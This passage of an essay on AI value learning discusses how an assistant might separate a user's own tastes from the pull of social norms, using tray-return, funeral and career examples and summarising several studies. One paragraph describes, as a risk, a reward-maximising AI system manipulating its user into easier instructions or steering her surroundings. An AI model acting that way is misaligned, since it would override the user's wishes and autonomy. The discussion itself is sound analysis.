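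Calling one country individualist and another collectivist also hides differences between people and within a single person. Luciano (2009) cites two Indian psychologists, Sinha and Tripathi, who rejected the common description of Indian culture as collectivist and argued that the same person can have both orientations. A large international study by Vivian Vignoles and colleagues found that independence and interdependence don't form a simple scale with the West at one end. According to a summary by Maricopa Community Colleges, the poorest samples scored highest on self-interest, and Western samples scored high on commitment to others.

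The findings about poverty and class suggest another objection, that people may report satisfaction with duty because they have few alternatives. A woman who depends on her relatives for a home may come to enjoy what they ask of her, which would be an adaptive preference. Inglehart and Oyserman (2004) describe values changing between generations as countries grow richer and people who worry less about survival give more priority to individual choice. If greater wealth causes this change, some of what looks like Indian or Chinese culture may result from lower incomes and may weaken as incomes rise.

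The objection doesn't explain the choices of pens, because the Mumbai students had the equivalent of about $250 a month to spend on extras and could take any of the five pens. The objection is more serious for the research on duty, because even a prosperous person may be unable to refuse her family without losing her place in it. To test it, researchers would have to compare people in the same country who could refuse without serious loss with people who couldn't, and see whether both found duty equally satisfying. If only those who couldn't refuse found it satisfying, dutiful acts would be much weaker evidence of what people value.

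### What a fixed discount would get wrong

A value learner that treated each student's chosen pen as their favourite would have been wrong about 16% of the Americans and 38% of the Indians. Its designer might correct for this with a smaller β. If the other four pens are equally attractive, the Boltzmann formula gives β times the favourite's lead over them as about 3.0 for the Americans and 1.9 for the Indians. But a smaller β treats the difference as randomness. A student who passes over the prettiest pen because another is more practical will probably do so again, and the learner would never infer the reason.

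Subtracting a fixed amount for social pressure causes a different problem. Suppose two women each give up a Saturday to help a cousin move house, and each favours helping over staying at home by 1 unit once social pressure is included. Without that pressure, the first woman would prefer to stay at home by 1 unit, but her family's expectations add 2 units in favour of helping. The second would prefer to help by 0.5 units anyway, and expectations add the other 0.5.

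| Amount subtracted for the norm | Estimate for both women | Error for the first (true value −1) | Error for the second (true value 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | 0 | −1.5 |
| 1.25 | −0.25 | 0.75 | −0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

A designer who set the discount at 2 after studying people like the first woman would wrongly conclude that the second dislikes helping her family. If people like the second woman are more common in one society, most of the mistakes will be about its members. Markus (2016) warns that people can make the same mistake when explaining one another's behaviour. Someone who assumes that actions come from personal preferences may regard people who act on others' expectations as irrational, deficient or immoral.

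Giving each country its own discount wouldn't solve the problem, because the evidence from India suggests a larger discount for some kinds of choice and a smaller one for others. An Indian student's choice of pen is weaker evidence of what they like than an American's. But Indian adults who help a relative who expects it report more satisfaction than Americans do, so the learner should perhaps discount that choice less. Indian students also differed from one another: 62% took their favourite pen, and a learner given only their nationality couldn't have distinguished them from the other 38%.

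## Computer models that infer norms separately from individual desires

A value learner could use the behaviour of several people to infer the norms they share and what each person wants, instead of subtracting a fixed amount for social pressure. Tan and Ong tested whether ordinary people reason this way about strangers, and built a computer model of that reasoning.

Tan and Ong showed 200 American adults two short stories. In one, Bailey finishes a meal in a restaurant with a tray-return station and leaves the tray on the table. Casey, who has been watching unnoticed, can ask Bailey to return it or say nothing. In the other, Avery throws some crumpled paper on a city street while Darcy looks on. Some participants estimated how desires and norms would affect behaviour, such as how likely Bailey would be to return the tray if there was a norm but Bailey didn't want to. Tan and Ong put these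 estimates into several models, calculated what an observer should conclude from each act, and compared the results with other participants' conclusions.

The three main models differ in how a norm affects an act:

- *Fully connected*: a norm can change what people want and can also affect what they do directly. This fits a mixed view, in which people partly internalise a rule but still feel its pressure.
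- *Joint effect*: norms and desires are independent of each other, and both affect what people do. Tan and Ong compare this to Kant's distinction between desire and duty. It also suits Sen's committed diner, who returns her tray without wanting to.
- *Desire mediation*: a norm affects what people do only by changing what they want. Tan and Ong compare this to Hume's view that only desires move people to act. Hausman's position is similar if "desire" covers everything in a person's total ranking.

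The table shows how closely each model's conclusions correlated with the participants' (1 would be a perfect match). The last two models each leave out either norms or desires.

| Model | Trays | Littering |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.944 | 0.934 |
| Joint effect | 0.974 | 0.887 |
| Desire mediation | 0.981 | 0.828 |
| Desires only | 0.944 | 0.772 |
| Norms only | 0.384 | 0.461 |

The tray story gave contradictory results. Participants thought a norm would affect whether Bailey wanted to return the tray, which contradicts the joint-effect model. They also thought it would make Bailey more likely to return the tray whatever Bailey wanted, which contradicts desire mediation. Yet both models matched the participants' conclusions better than the fully connected model did, and even the model without norms did equally well. Tan and Ong suggest that participants differed too much for the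 averages to show which model they were using. Many were also sure from the start that the norm existed, so seeing someone comply could hardly make them surer.

The littering story separated the models better, probably because the norm and the desire conflict. In the desire-mediation model, Avery's dropping the paper is explained mainly by a desire to litter, so the estimated probability of a norm against littering stays too high. In the fully connected model, a norm would also have restrained Avery directly, so the littering is stronger evidence that no such norm exists. Participants' conclusions were closer to those of the fully connected model.

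Averaged over both stories, the correlation for the fully connected model is only slightly higher than for the joint-effect model (0.939 against 0.931). The participants' direct estimates are better evidence for the fully connected model than these correlations.

People seem to reason similarly about relationships. In *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, participants inferred how close two characters were from whether and how they shared food. A model that inferred closeness from the act alone predicted the direction of these judgements, but not how they depended on the characters' desires and the effort involved. A model that also included desires and effort captured this dependence.

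### How other diners help

A small calculation shows why it helps to watch several people. Suppose that a visitor to a foreign canteen thinks there is a 50% chance of a tray-return norm, and a 50% chance that any given diner likes returning trays. The two are independent, as in the joint-effect model, and diners return their trays this often:

| | Norm | No norm |
|---|---|---|
| Likes returning trays | 95% | 80% |
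| Doesn't like it | 70% | 10% |

When the first diner returns her tray, the visitor should raise the probability that she likes returning trays to 69%, and the probability of a norm to 65%. If nine more diners return their trays, the visitor can be almost certain that there is a norm. The probability that the first diner likes returning trays then falls to 58%, because the norm is enough to explain what she did.

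This inference assumes that all the diners face the same norm while their tastes vary independently. Suppose there is no norm, but everyone in the country likes returning trays. They would return 80% of them, close to the 82.5% the visitor would expect in a canteen with a norm, so the visitor would easily mistake the shared taste for a norm. A scolding would help distinguish the two, since people rarely scold strangers for having different tastes.

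### Simulated farmers and cleaners

Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, used the same assumption to build software agents that learn norms and follow them. Their agents play a norm-augmented Markov game. In an ordinary Markov game, several agents act step by step in a shared environment, and each receives rewards that depend on what happens. Oldenburg and Tan added beliefs about norms and a cost for breaking them. Their formula for the resulting reward of agent i is equivalent to

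R′_i = R_i − Σ_n P_i(n) × C_i(n) × V(n)

- R_i is the agent's individual reward, for instance from eating an apple. Oldenburg and Tan treat it as the agent's desires.
- P_i(n) is how probable the agent thinks it is that norm n is in force, given what it has seen.
- C_i(n) is the cost to this agent of breaking norm n.
- V(n) is 1 if the agent's behaviour breaks norm n, and 0 if it doesn't.
- Σ_n adds up the expected costs for all the possible norms.

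Suppose taking an apple from a neighbour's land is worth 1 to an agent, but breaking a rule against taking it lowers that value by 2. If the agent is 80% sure the rule exists, taking the apple has an expected value of 1 − 0.8 × 2 = −0.6, so the agent leaves it. If the agent is only 40% sure, the expected value is 0.2, so the agent takes the apple. To save computation, the agents in the experiments used shortcuts, such as obeying every norm whose probability was above a threshold.

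The agents lived among apple trees by a river. Apples grew back more slowly as the river got dirtier, and cleaning it took effort. In one experiment, a newcomer watched three experienced agents who followed five norms. For example, cleaners had to clean the river when it was more than 30% dirty, and farmers had to pay them in apples. The newcomer had to pick out the five norms from 68 possible ones. It assumed that the others had the same norms, knew them for certain, and chose according to the Boltzmann formula. If they repeatedly passed up a benefit, that was evidence of a norm.

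The newcomer learned most of the norms within 300 steps, while systems that learn from punishments by trial and error need millions. It was least sure about the farmers' duty to pay, giving it a probability of only about 40%. Farmers had to run after their cleaner to pay, and when they failed to, the newcomer often took this as a sign that the duty didn't exist.

The newcomer also inferred many norms that didn't exist. By the end, it had found 83% of the real norms on average, but only 32% of the norms it had accepted were real. When the experienced agents followed just one norm, that share was 6%. Watching for longer helped the newcomer find more real norms, but also led it to accept more false ones.

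Some of the false norms came from side effects. The newcomer concluded, for instance, that agents must not move when the river was more than 55% dirty. No agent did so, because the cleaners never let the river get that dirty. Others came from overlapping rules. The newcomer assessed each rule separately, so it could accept several similar rules when one of them already explained what it saw.

Useless norms can also arise without anyone to copy. In another experiment, three agents with no established norms tried out possible rules while watching one another. They came to agree on a set of norms, many of which served no purpose. Each agent assumed that the others already knew the norms, so it could mistake their experiments for obedience. The Princeton students made a similar mistake about drinking, but in the experiment the mistaken belief created the norm.

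### What the violation cost represents

The subscript in C_i shows that each agent has its own cost of breaking a norm. Agents may agree that a rule exists, but one may mind breaking it much more than another. Like the norm weight in economists' utility functions, C_i doesn't show whether the agent values complying or only fears criticism. Oldenburg and Tan describe the cost as intrinsic motivation, but they also allow that an agent might comply for strategic reasons. They set the question of motives aside in their experiments because engineers can often build a wish to comply into a machine.

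Sen and Hausman could both accept the formula, with Sen calling R_i the agent's preference and Hausman giving that name to R′_i.

The cost also applies whether or not anyone is watching. This fits Bea, who returns her tray from duty, better than Cleo, who does it for approval. To represent Cleo, the designer would have to make the cost depend on who is present. The newcomer in the experiment wouldn't tell them apart anyway, because it infers which rules exist but not how much each agent minds breaking them, or why.

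The model is given the rewards in the game, so it doesn't have to discover what the other players want. It uses those rewards to work out what they would do without a norm. A value learner that observes people has no such list of rewards, and its main task is to find out what people want.

### Rules as limits on what people do

A related method infers norms and tastes together, but treats a norm as a strict limit on the options, much as Erna's manners limit hers. In *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) simulated travellers crossing a small grid. Some liked walking on grass and others on rocks, but none could enter water. The program received 20 routes with no labels showing which kind of traveller had taken each. It sorted them into two groups, estimated each group's tastes, and marked a square as forbidden if doing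 so made the observed routes sufficiently more probable.

The program recovered both tastes and found the water, but it also marked some ordinary squares as forbidden just because nobody had gone there. A more important weakness for social norms is that the method can't represent a rule that people sometimes break, so it would have missed any tray-return norm in Singapore during the years when most diners left their trays on the table.

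Observing travellers with different tastes is useful because one person's behaviour in one setting fits two explanations. According to *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), someone who pursues a reward within a limit acts, under certain conditions, like someone without the limit whose reward is suitably lower. A learner could therefore ignore the limit and still describe the behaviour correctly. But the reward it inferred might give wrong predictions where the limits differ, as with the household robot that learned about trays in a canteen.

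*Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (2023) gives a condition for identifying a limit exactly when the learner assumes little about its form. There must be as many distinct experts as there are combinations of situation and action, and each expert must go right up to the limit. A grid of 36 squares with five possible moves would require 180 experts. Shah and colleagues managed with far fewer routes because they assumed that each square was either allowed or forbidden.

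All these methods are harder to apply when people follow different rules. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats this as a separate problem from finding one rule that everybody shares. For example, a learner might face this problem in a canteen where locals and tourists follow different rules.

### Recent work on values, coordination and unfamiliar norms

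Some newer models focus on individual values and leave out norms. Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, had people choose between two ways of dividing points between themselves and another player. Their model starts with a range of possibilities for how much the chooser cares about her own payoff, the other player's payoff and any inequality between them, and updates these possibilities after each choice. In simulations, its estimates of the choosers' altruism correlated at 0.886 with the true values after 24 rounds. Most of the real participants gave some weight to a stranger's payoff, but about nine times as much to their own.

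Stanley and colleagues deliberately set social norms aside. They also warn that when a utility function leaves out a motive, its influence can show up in the estimates of other motives. By the same reasoning, someone who shares with a stranger because she thinks others expect it will appear to care about the stranger. The simulations couldn't reveal this error because the simulated choosers had no norms.

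In *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 96 people play a game in which a pedestrian and a driver each try to cross an intersection first without colliding. From 3,456 encounters, they derived three principles of good coordination: make the outcome clear early, have one side claim priority while the other yields, and respect whoever has the advantage. They added these principles to a language model's instructions and trained a faster program to copy the model's decisions.

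When this program played with people, the pair's total score was nearly four times as high as with a version that lacked the principles, and 43% higher than when two people played together. In simulated games, programs trained to imitate the human players did worse than this program, even if they had learned only from the best encounters. The principles therefore seem to add something that imitation doesn't provide, although the total score was only 12% higher than with a version that simply put avoiding collisions first.

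The study is less helpful for separating norms from desires. It uses how far and how fast both players have moved to estimate how much they care about each other. A driver who slows down because the pedestrian has priority would therefore appear more altruistic, whatever the driver feels about the pedestrian.

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI systems can learn norms they have never encountered. In its simulated cafés and shops, a newcomer has its own errand and must discover one of 50 invented rules, such as queuing in a zigzag. The newcomer loses points if it breaks the rule, and a red cross appears on anyone who does. After 200 steps of practice, Claude Opus 5, the best of the language models tested, achieved 95.7% of its goals, but it completed its errand without breaking the rule in only 55.3% of trials. GPT-5.6 Sol managed this in 44.0% of trials, and in 90.7%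 when the researchers told it the rule, so the main difficulty was discovering the rules rather than following them.

The models learned mainly from their own penalties. In one trial, GPT-5.6 Sol believed it had to keep away from members of other groups, although it had seen other agents break this supposed rule 173 times without penalty. It revised this belief only after it was penalized itself. The newcomer in the orchard made almost the opposite mistake, inferring too much from what others did.

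### Behaviour and simplicity are not enough

Suppose a value learner could predict exactly what a person would do in every situation, with or without an audience. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that it still couldn't work out from her behaviour alone what she wants. They divide a person into a reward function R, which says what she wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes all her biases and weaknesses. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, π:

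p(R) = π

For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. Suppose a diner returns her tray when people are watching and leaves it when she is alone. She may want approval and act sensibly to get it. She may want a clean dining hall but get lazy when no one is watching. Or she may want to leave her tray but lose her nerve in front of others.

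We can specify these three explanations so that they predict the same behaviour everywhere, and then no further observation can decide between them. We could calculate separate numbers for taste and norm from the 73% and 27% return rates only because we assumed that diners choose in the same way in both halls.

Scientists often choose between theories that fit the evidence equally well by taking the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a theory. Some absurd explanations turn out to be among the simplest:

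- The person wants nothing, and her planner just produces her behaviour.
- She wants to do exactly what she does at every moment, and succeeds perfectly.
- She wants to avoid everything she does, and fails perfectly.

Each of these needs little more than a description of her behaviour. A sensible explanation must also identify which of her acts were mistakes and how serious they were, so it will probably be longer. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it will be longer but don't prove it. They also show that simplicity can't rule out the explanation that she tries to frustrate her own preferences, because reversing a sensible explanation produces one that is about as simple.

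The second absurd explanation resembles the revealed-preference theory that Sen criticised, and it cannot account for someone who gives in to a norm and regrets it.

In Armstrong and Mindermann's other example, a poker player, Alice, has a strong hand against a very confident opponent, Bob, and stays in instead of folding. She may want to win money and think that Bob's cards are probably worse. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and infer from his confidence that his cards are better. These opposite motives lead to the same move. We could look at how she reasoned, or watch her play when she knows Bob's cards, but we would still need assumptions about what her thoughts and actions mean.

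They apply the same analysis to manipulation. If someone behaves differently after seeing a manipulative advertisement, we can say that the advertisement changed what she wants, or that she still wants the same things but the advertisement overrode her wishes. Both descriptions fit everything she does, as they do for the diner whose parents scolded her about trays.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour. The models of norms include some of these. One is that β in the Boltzmann formula is positive, which rules out a person who fails at everything. Another is the shared-norm assumption, which attributes what people have in common to norms and their differences to individual desires. The shared-norm assumption may work well for trays, but it would misclassify values that nearly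 everyone holds. If everyone in a town looked after their elderly parents out of love, a learner could easily conclude that they were obeying a rule.

Designers could instead take their assumptions from people, who often agree about one another's motives. Tan and Ong did this by building their models from participants' estimates, but all the participants were American. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Joan Miller found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. A model that relied on one group's assumptions could therefore infer the wrong motives for people in the other.

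## Whether a value learner should remove, keep or separate the influence of norms

Even a value learner that had correctly separated a diner's taste from the influence of a norm would need a policy for using the two numbers. In the comparison of two food halls, the average diner disliked returning her tray (v = −1) but gave more weight to the norm (w = 2). Designers could choose among at least four policies:

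- *Remove the norm*: the assistant serves her taste alone.
- *Keep the norm*: the assistant treats whatever she does under the norm as what she values.
- *Record it separately*: the assistant stores her taste, her norm weight and the conditions under which the norm applies.
- *Treat norms as limits on the assistant*: the assistant obeys the rules of the place itself, and doesn't use them as information about her.

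Suppose the assistant is a robot that goes to lunch with her, suggests what to do with the tray and then does it. The norm may hold, it may have lapsed, or she may be wrong about it:

| Policy | Norm holds | Norm has lapsed | She thinks it holds, but nobody minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the norm | Leave the tray | Leave | Leave |
| Keep the norm | Return the tray | Return | Return |
| Record it separately | Return | Leave | Tell her, then leave |
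| Treat norms as limits on the robot | Return | Leave | Leave |

The robot that removes the norm uses only the −1. The robot that keeps it learned a single total, −1 + 2 = 1, in a hall where the norm held, and applies that total everywhere. The robot that records the two numbers separately calculates −1 + 2e, where e is 1 if others expect her to return the tray and 0 if they don't. The robot that treats norms as limits returns the tray wherever there is a rule and otherwise does what she likes.

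By her own total in each hall, she is 1 worse off at every lunch where the robot removes the norm's influence while the norm holds, or keeps it after the norm has lapsed. When she is wrong about the norm, the robot should explain before it acts, because her discomfort depends on what she believes. If it left the tray without explaining, she might spend the afternoon thinking that everyone in the hall disapproved of her.

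Recording the norm separately and treating it as a limit lead to the same acts here, but only because this diner cares enough about the norm. For a diner with v = −1 and w = 0.5, the total for returning the tray is −0.5 even in a hall where everybody minds trays being left. A robot that acts on her recorded preferences leaves the tray, while one that treats the rule as a limit on itself carries it back.

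### Removing the norm

Those who favor removal usually argue that a value learner shouldn't mistake other people's demands for the user's own values. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, object that preference data mix values with impulse purchases, addiction, passing fads and social pressure. If someone puts her career before her relationships, the data look the same whether she is ambitious or giving in to pressure. They add that companies have learned to exploit people while claiming to serve their preferences. An assistant that learned from choices made under pressure could end up serving whoever had pressured the user most.

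*Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes and criticises a related procedure that economists use. When someone's choices are inconsistent, the economist treats some of them as mistakes, reconstructs the preferences the person would have acted on without those mistakes, and uses those preferences to judge what is good for the person.

Infante and colleagues accept that this works in some cases. Energy companies may sell the same product under different tariffs, and customers often fail to pick the cheapest when the tariffs are complicated. Few would deny that these customers would rather pay less. The diner who wrongly thinks that people mind about trays is in a similar position. The assistant can correct her factual mistake and see what she then wants to do.

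Removing the influence of a norm that really exists is different, because the diner isn't making an obvious mistake. Edelman and colleagues want to separate values from pressure, but they don't think purification alone can do it. Somebody has to decide what counts as full information, or which circumstances make a choice unreliable, and they can't settle either question from the preferences alone.

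### Whether there is a purified preference to find

Infante and colleagues object more radically that there may be no genuine preference to recover. They describe an experiment in which students who chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while those who were given the mug and could then sell it valued it at $7.12. Both groups could go home with the same things. The difference seems irrational, but that doesn't tell us whether $3.12 is too low or $7.12 is too high.

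*‘On the Econ within’* (2016), a reply to Hausman by the same three economists, describes a man called Joe, who cares about his health and appearance but also about small pleasures. In a cafeteria that displays cake prominently, he chooses cake. Later, in front of the mirror and no longer hungry, he regrets it. But he might also have regretted having to eat the cheaper fruit if he had come without enough money for the cake, so his regret doesn't show that he truly prefers fruit. Asking him which setting brings out his true self doesn't help much either, since his answer may depend on where he is when we ask.

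They think anyone who insists that Joe has one correct preference is assuming an "inner rational agent", a hidden capacity to weigh everything in the same way whatever the setting. They see no general reason to believe that people have this capacity. Psychologists don't need it to explain Joe's choices either, because knowing how his surroundings direct his attention is enough.

The same objection applies to the diner. Removing the norm's influence means treating what she would choose in an empty hall as what she really wants in a full one. If anything, purification is harder to justify here than in Joe's case. She can reason perfectly well and still care about other people's opinions, which usually have some bearing on her interests, whereas the position of a cake on a counter has no obvious bearing on his.

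*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends *preference purification*, arguing that it needs no inner agent if it relies on structural rationality instead of on how well a person reasons. Philosophers usually take structural rationality to mean that a person's attitudes fit together. This defence may answer the charge of bad psychology, but it gives no reason to remove the influence of norms, because a diner who returns her tray in one hall and leaves it in another has attitudes that fit together well. *Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* finds that approaches differ mainly in the principle they use to infer people's welfare from their behaviour. Some assume that what is good for a person doesn't change with the context, and others defer to the consumer's choice. For tray returns, the assumption that preferences don't change looks weaker.

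### A funeral

Removing a norm's influence can do harm when the norm gives an act its meaning. Suppose a man who hates suits asks his assistant what to wear to his father's funeral. The assistant has noticed that he wears a suit only where people expect it. Comparing those occasions with the rest of his life, it estimates v = −3 for wearing a suit and w = 5. It then removes the norm's influence and recommends shorts, even though the norm is what makes wearing a suit to a funeral a sign of respect.

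He would probably be mortified, and his family might be hurt. But the advice would be bad even if nobody commented. He wants to honour his father, and people in his community do that by wearing a dark suit, which would just be uncomfortable clothing without the norm. Edelman and colleagues give the similar examples of applause and bowing, which express appreciation or respect because of a norm.

This exposes a flaw in using v to measure what is a person's own. The man's wish to honour his father is his own, but it gives him a reason to wear a suit only where the norm exists, so the learner includes it in w, along with any fear of what his aunts would say. Tan and colleagues similarly distinguish following a norm merely because it is convenient from cases where the influence of others is part of the value itself, as in a parent's concern for a child or a feminist's wish to uphold a norm of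 equality.

A defender of removal could answer that the assistant should remove only the influence of his fear of the aunts. That is sensible, but the assistant would then need to know why he wears the suit. It can't learn this by comparing places where people expect suits with places where they don't.

### Keeping the norm, and a career

The funeral example might suggest that assistants should leave the influence of norms in place and accept people's choices as they are. This policy is modest, because a user has usually weighed considerations that the assistant doesn't know about. It also fits Hausman's view of preferences as total rankings. Keeping the norm will rarely cause trouble when the assistant works in the same setting it learned from.

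Keeping a norm's influence causes problems when the user would like to escape the norm. Suppose Lena trained as a surveyor but gave up her career because her husband's family disapproved of it. Going back to work is worth 3 to her, and the family's full disapproval would subtract 4. The total is −1, so she doesn't apply for jobs. An assistant that keeps the norm's influence infers that she doesn't want to work, so it stops showing her vacancies and suggests recipes instead.

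Lena's total, 3 − 4e, becomes positive once the disapproval falls below 75% of its full strength. That could happen if she moved away or a sister-in-law took a job. The disapproval may already be that low if her family never minded as much as she thought, just as men in Riyadh underestimated other men's support for women working. By then the assistant would have hidden the information that might have led her to reconsider. It would also take her inactivity as further evidence that it was right.

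Removing the norm's influence wouldn't serve her well either. An assistant that saw only the 3 would urge her to apply at once, even though, by her own reckoning, applying would leave her worse off while her family still fully disapproved. If she depends on them for a home, the advice could be dangerous.

Hausman could redescribe her options, as with Erna's apples, so that her refusal to work against her family's wishes doesn't show how she ranks working with their approval. This is a good answer, but an assistant that used such descriptions would be recording the norm and its conditions separately instead of keeping one total.

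### Recording the conditions

With a conditional record, the assistant can give better advice about Lena, the diner and the man at the funeral than it could with a single total. It also often doesn't have to decide which motives are the user's own.

The diner from the earlier example dislikes walking to the rack (−1), but her upbringing makes her feel guilty about leaving a tray anywhere (1.5). A designer who wants to remove the influence of norms must decide whether her guilt is part of it. If it is, the assistant should advise her to leave the tray; if not, it should advise her to return it. An assistant with a conditional record can note that she will feel guilty wherever she eats, and so advise her to return the tray. It doesn't have to settle whether a preference instilled by her parents is autonomous.

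The policy also tolerates some error in the estimates. If the diner still felt half the pressure in the second hall, the correct values would be v = −3 and w = 4 instead of −1 and 2, but the best advice for each hall would not change. The error would matter in a hall unlike either of these, but there the assistant should ask her anyway.

Acting on a conditional record over a long period is riskier. Tan and colleagues consider an AI system whose reward depends on the context, and which tries to maximise its total reward over time:

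U = R(s₁, c₁) + R(s₂, c₂) + … + R(s_T, c_T)

Here, s is the situation at each step, c is the context (such as the user's current instruction), and R is the reward. A system like this has an incentive to bring about contexts that yield high reward. It might, for instance, manipulate its user into giving it easier instructions.

Norms could work as contexts in the same way, giving the robot reasons to change the diner's surroundings in ways she didn't ask for. If she values complying, her best outcome is worth 1 where the norm holds and 0 where it doesn't, so the robot has a reason to take her to the strictest hall in the city or encourage other diners to stare. If she complies only to avoid embarrassment, her best outcome where the norm holds is worth −1, so the robot has a reason to keep her away from other people.

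Tan and colleagues suggest giving the system preferences that are complete within any sequence of contexts but don't rank one sequence against another. The robot would then handle the tray as well as it could in each hall without any settled tendency to prefer one hall. They acknowledge that nobody knows how to do this at scale. Another drawback is that someone who really does want to get away from a norm, like the woman who wears a veil only because others expect it, would have to tell the assistant, because it wouldn't infer that wish from her conduct.

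A detailed record of this kind is also sensitive. Anyone who obtained it would know what the user does when she thinks nobody is looking, and how much she would give up to avoid disapproval. An employer or an advertiser could use that knowledge to their advantage.

Tan and colleagues regard models of norm-dependent preferences as only a partial solution. Such a model can predict that Lena will stay at home while her in-laws disapprove, but it doesn't show whether their influence on her is acceptable, and they point out that many norms are oppressive. They would rather align an assistant with an ideal of good assistance than with preferences of any kind. They suggest that a good assistant doesn't assume it knows for certain what someone wants, or carry preferences over from one context to another without reason. When a choice is hard, it helps the person make an informed decision without pretending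 to know which option is better. It also leaves room for her values to change, without manipulating her.

For Lena, this would mean showing her the vacancies, perhaps asking whether anything at home had changed, and leaving the decision to her. That seems right, and a conditional record would help the assistant do it. The assistant would use the record more to work out what to ask her than as something to maximise.

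### Whether pride and shame count

An assistant sometimes helps decide who sees what its user does, for example when a fitness app offers to publish her gym visits. Whether publishing them is good for her depends partly on whether pride and shame count as part of her welfare.

Butera, Metcalfe and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Welfare Effects of Shame and Pride*, developed a way to put a money value on what people gain or lose from their social image. They used it in experiments on exercise and charitable behaviour. Public recognition encouraged the desired behaviour in every experiment, but it significantly raised the welfare of people who performed well and significantly lowered that of people who performed badly. Fries (2023), in *Replication Report*, computationally reproduced the original results of one of the experiments, a task requiring real effort.

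The finding is a problem for any assistant that judges a norm's benefits by how much people do what it encourages. Two gym members might both train more often once the gym's app publishes their visits, one because she loves being near the top of the list and the other because she dreads being at the bottom. The second would pay to have her name taken off. Their attendance might rise by the same amount, so an assistant that kept the norm's influence would conclude that publication suited them both.

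Humiliation is unpleasant whatever causes it, so an assistant that left social image out of welfare altogether, on the ground that only the exercise does anyone any good, would serve the man in shorts at the funeral badly. But counting social image in full would give the people most ready to shame others the most influence on the assistant's advice. Lena's in-laws could make it advise her against any job by being nasty enough to her.

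A value learner can count shame as a harm without treating it as evidence of what the person values. The assistant would warn Lena that her application might cause an argument, as it would warn her about a long commute, but it wouldn't infer that she disapproves of working mothers. Pride needs a further qualification, because a person can enjoy being first on a list only if someone else is lower. The company that runs the app for both gym members should take this into account, even though an assistant serving only one of them can overlook it.

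### What the user wants to want

An assistant could consult the user's preferences about her own preferences instead of letting a designer decide which influences to remove. Stuart Armstrong, who proved with Mindermann that behaviour alone can't reveal what people want, has worked out a research agenda along these lines.

Armstrong starts from the mental comparisons people make between two situations in a single respect, such as being rich and being poor. He calls these *partial preferences*. The learner would find them by asking short hypothetical questions that disturb the person as little as possible, because a long series of questions can create new preferences. It would estimate how strong each one is and combine them into a utility function. Preferences about preferences, or *meta-preferences*, would then raise or lower the weight given to other preferences.

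The diner may wish, for example, that she cared less about what strangers think. If the wish is faint, the learner might reduce her norm weight from 2 to 1.6. Her total in the crowded hall would still be 0.6, so the robot would return the tray. If the wish is strong enough to bring the weight below 1, the robot should leave the tray. Another diner may want to be the sort of person who clears up after herself, so the learner would raise her norm weight. In Armstrong's scheme, a meta-preference doesn't automatically override other preferences. A vague desire to live up to some formal standard needn't outweigh a strong love for a particular person.

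This is attractive because two people with the same v and w can receive different advice if they feel differently about the norm. It also lets the man at the funeral say that he is glad to be moved by the custom.

But meta-preferences also come from other people. The diner may wish she were less concerned about strangers because her friends admire independence, and Lena may wish she were content at home because her in-laws say a good wife would be. As Watson objected to Frankfurt, a desire about one's desires is still just a desire. Armstrong calls his starting point a normative assumption, a decision to treat certain mental states as a person's preferences, and doesn't claim to have discovered people's true selves. He also doesn't solve the problem of meta-preferences that refer to themselves.

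Interviews are another way to find out what people would endorse. Edelman and colleagues describe Moral Graph Elicitation, in which a language model asks people how a chatbot should respond in a difficult case, such as a Christian girl considering an abortion. Some participants began with answers like "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible". On further reflection, they said they would pay attention to whether the girl could talk to mentors with more life experience, and to how her choice related to her own faith and conscience. Participants also judged which values it would be wiser to follow in a given situation. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% thought the process and its result were fair, even if their own value hadn't won.

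This is encouraging, but the method assumes a particular definition of a value. It filters out slogans and things that people care about only as a means to something else. "As it says in the Bible" may be a slogan that some believers picked up from others, but it may also be the most sincere answer that other believers can give. An interviewer who keeps asking them for something deeper is also putting pressure on them.

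### What AI companies ask of their models

Developers already have to take some position on this when they describe how their models should treat users. OpenAI's description is its Model Spec, which covers how models should follow instructions, resolve conflicts and respect users' freedom, according to *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*. OpenAI announced a new version in February 2025 in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which says that models should "empower users to make their own best decisions". OpenAI wants them to avoid steering users with an agenda, but also to try to understand users' goals, clarify assumptions and give critical feedback where appropriate.

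An assistant that followed this guidance would try to find out what Lena was aiming for. It wouldn't quietly drop the vacancies from her feed or campaign for her to go back to work. The guidance fits a conditional record better than removing or keeping the norm, although it mentions none of these options.

Anthropic's equivalent, *Claude's Constitution*, describes at length the values and behaviour the company intends its Claude models to have. It plays a crucial part in their training, and Anthropic treats it as the final authority on Claude's character.

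Edelman and colleagues object to relying on such documents because ordinary text doesn't specify how its principles relate. For example, a student may ask a model that is supposed to be helpful for the answers to a take-home exam. Giving the answers would help the student pass, but refusing might help the student learn, and the word "helpful" doesn't determine which the model should do. Nor does it determine whether helping Lena means respecting her present choice or questioning it. Edelman and colleagues want more structured descriptions of values, but concede that these are still mostly theoretical. Until such descriptions exist, written guidance for a model to ask the user is probably more useful than a formula that makes asking unnecessary.

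### Norms as limits on the assistant

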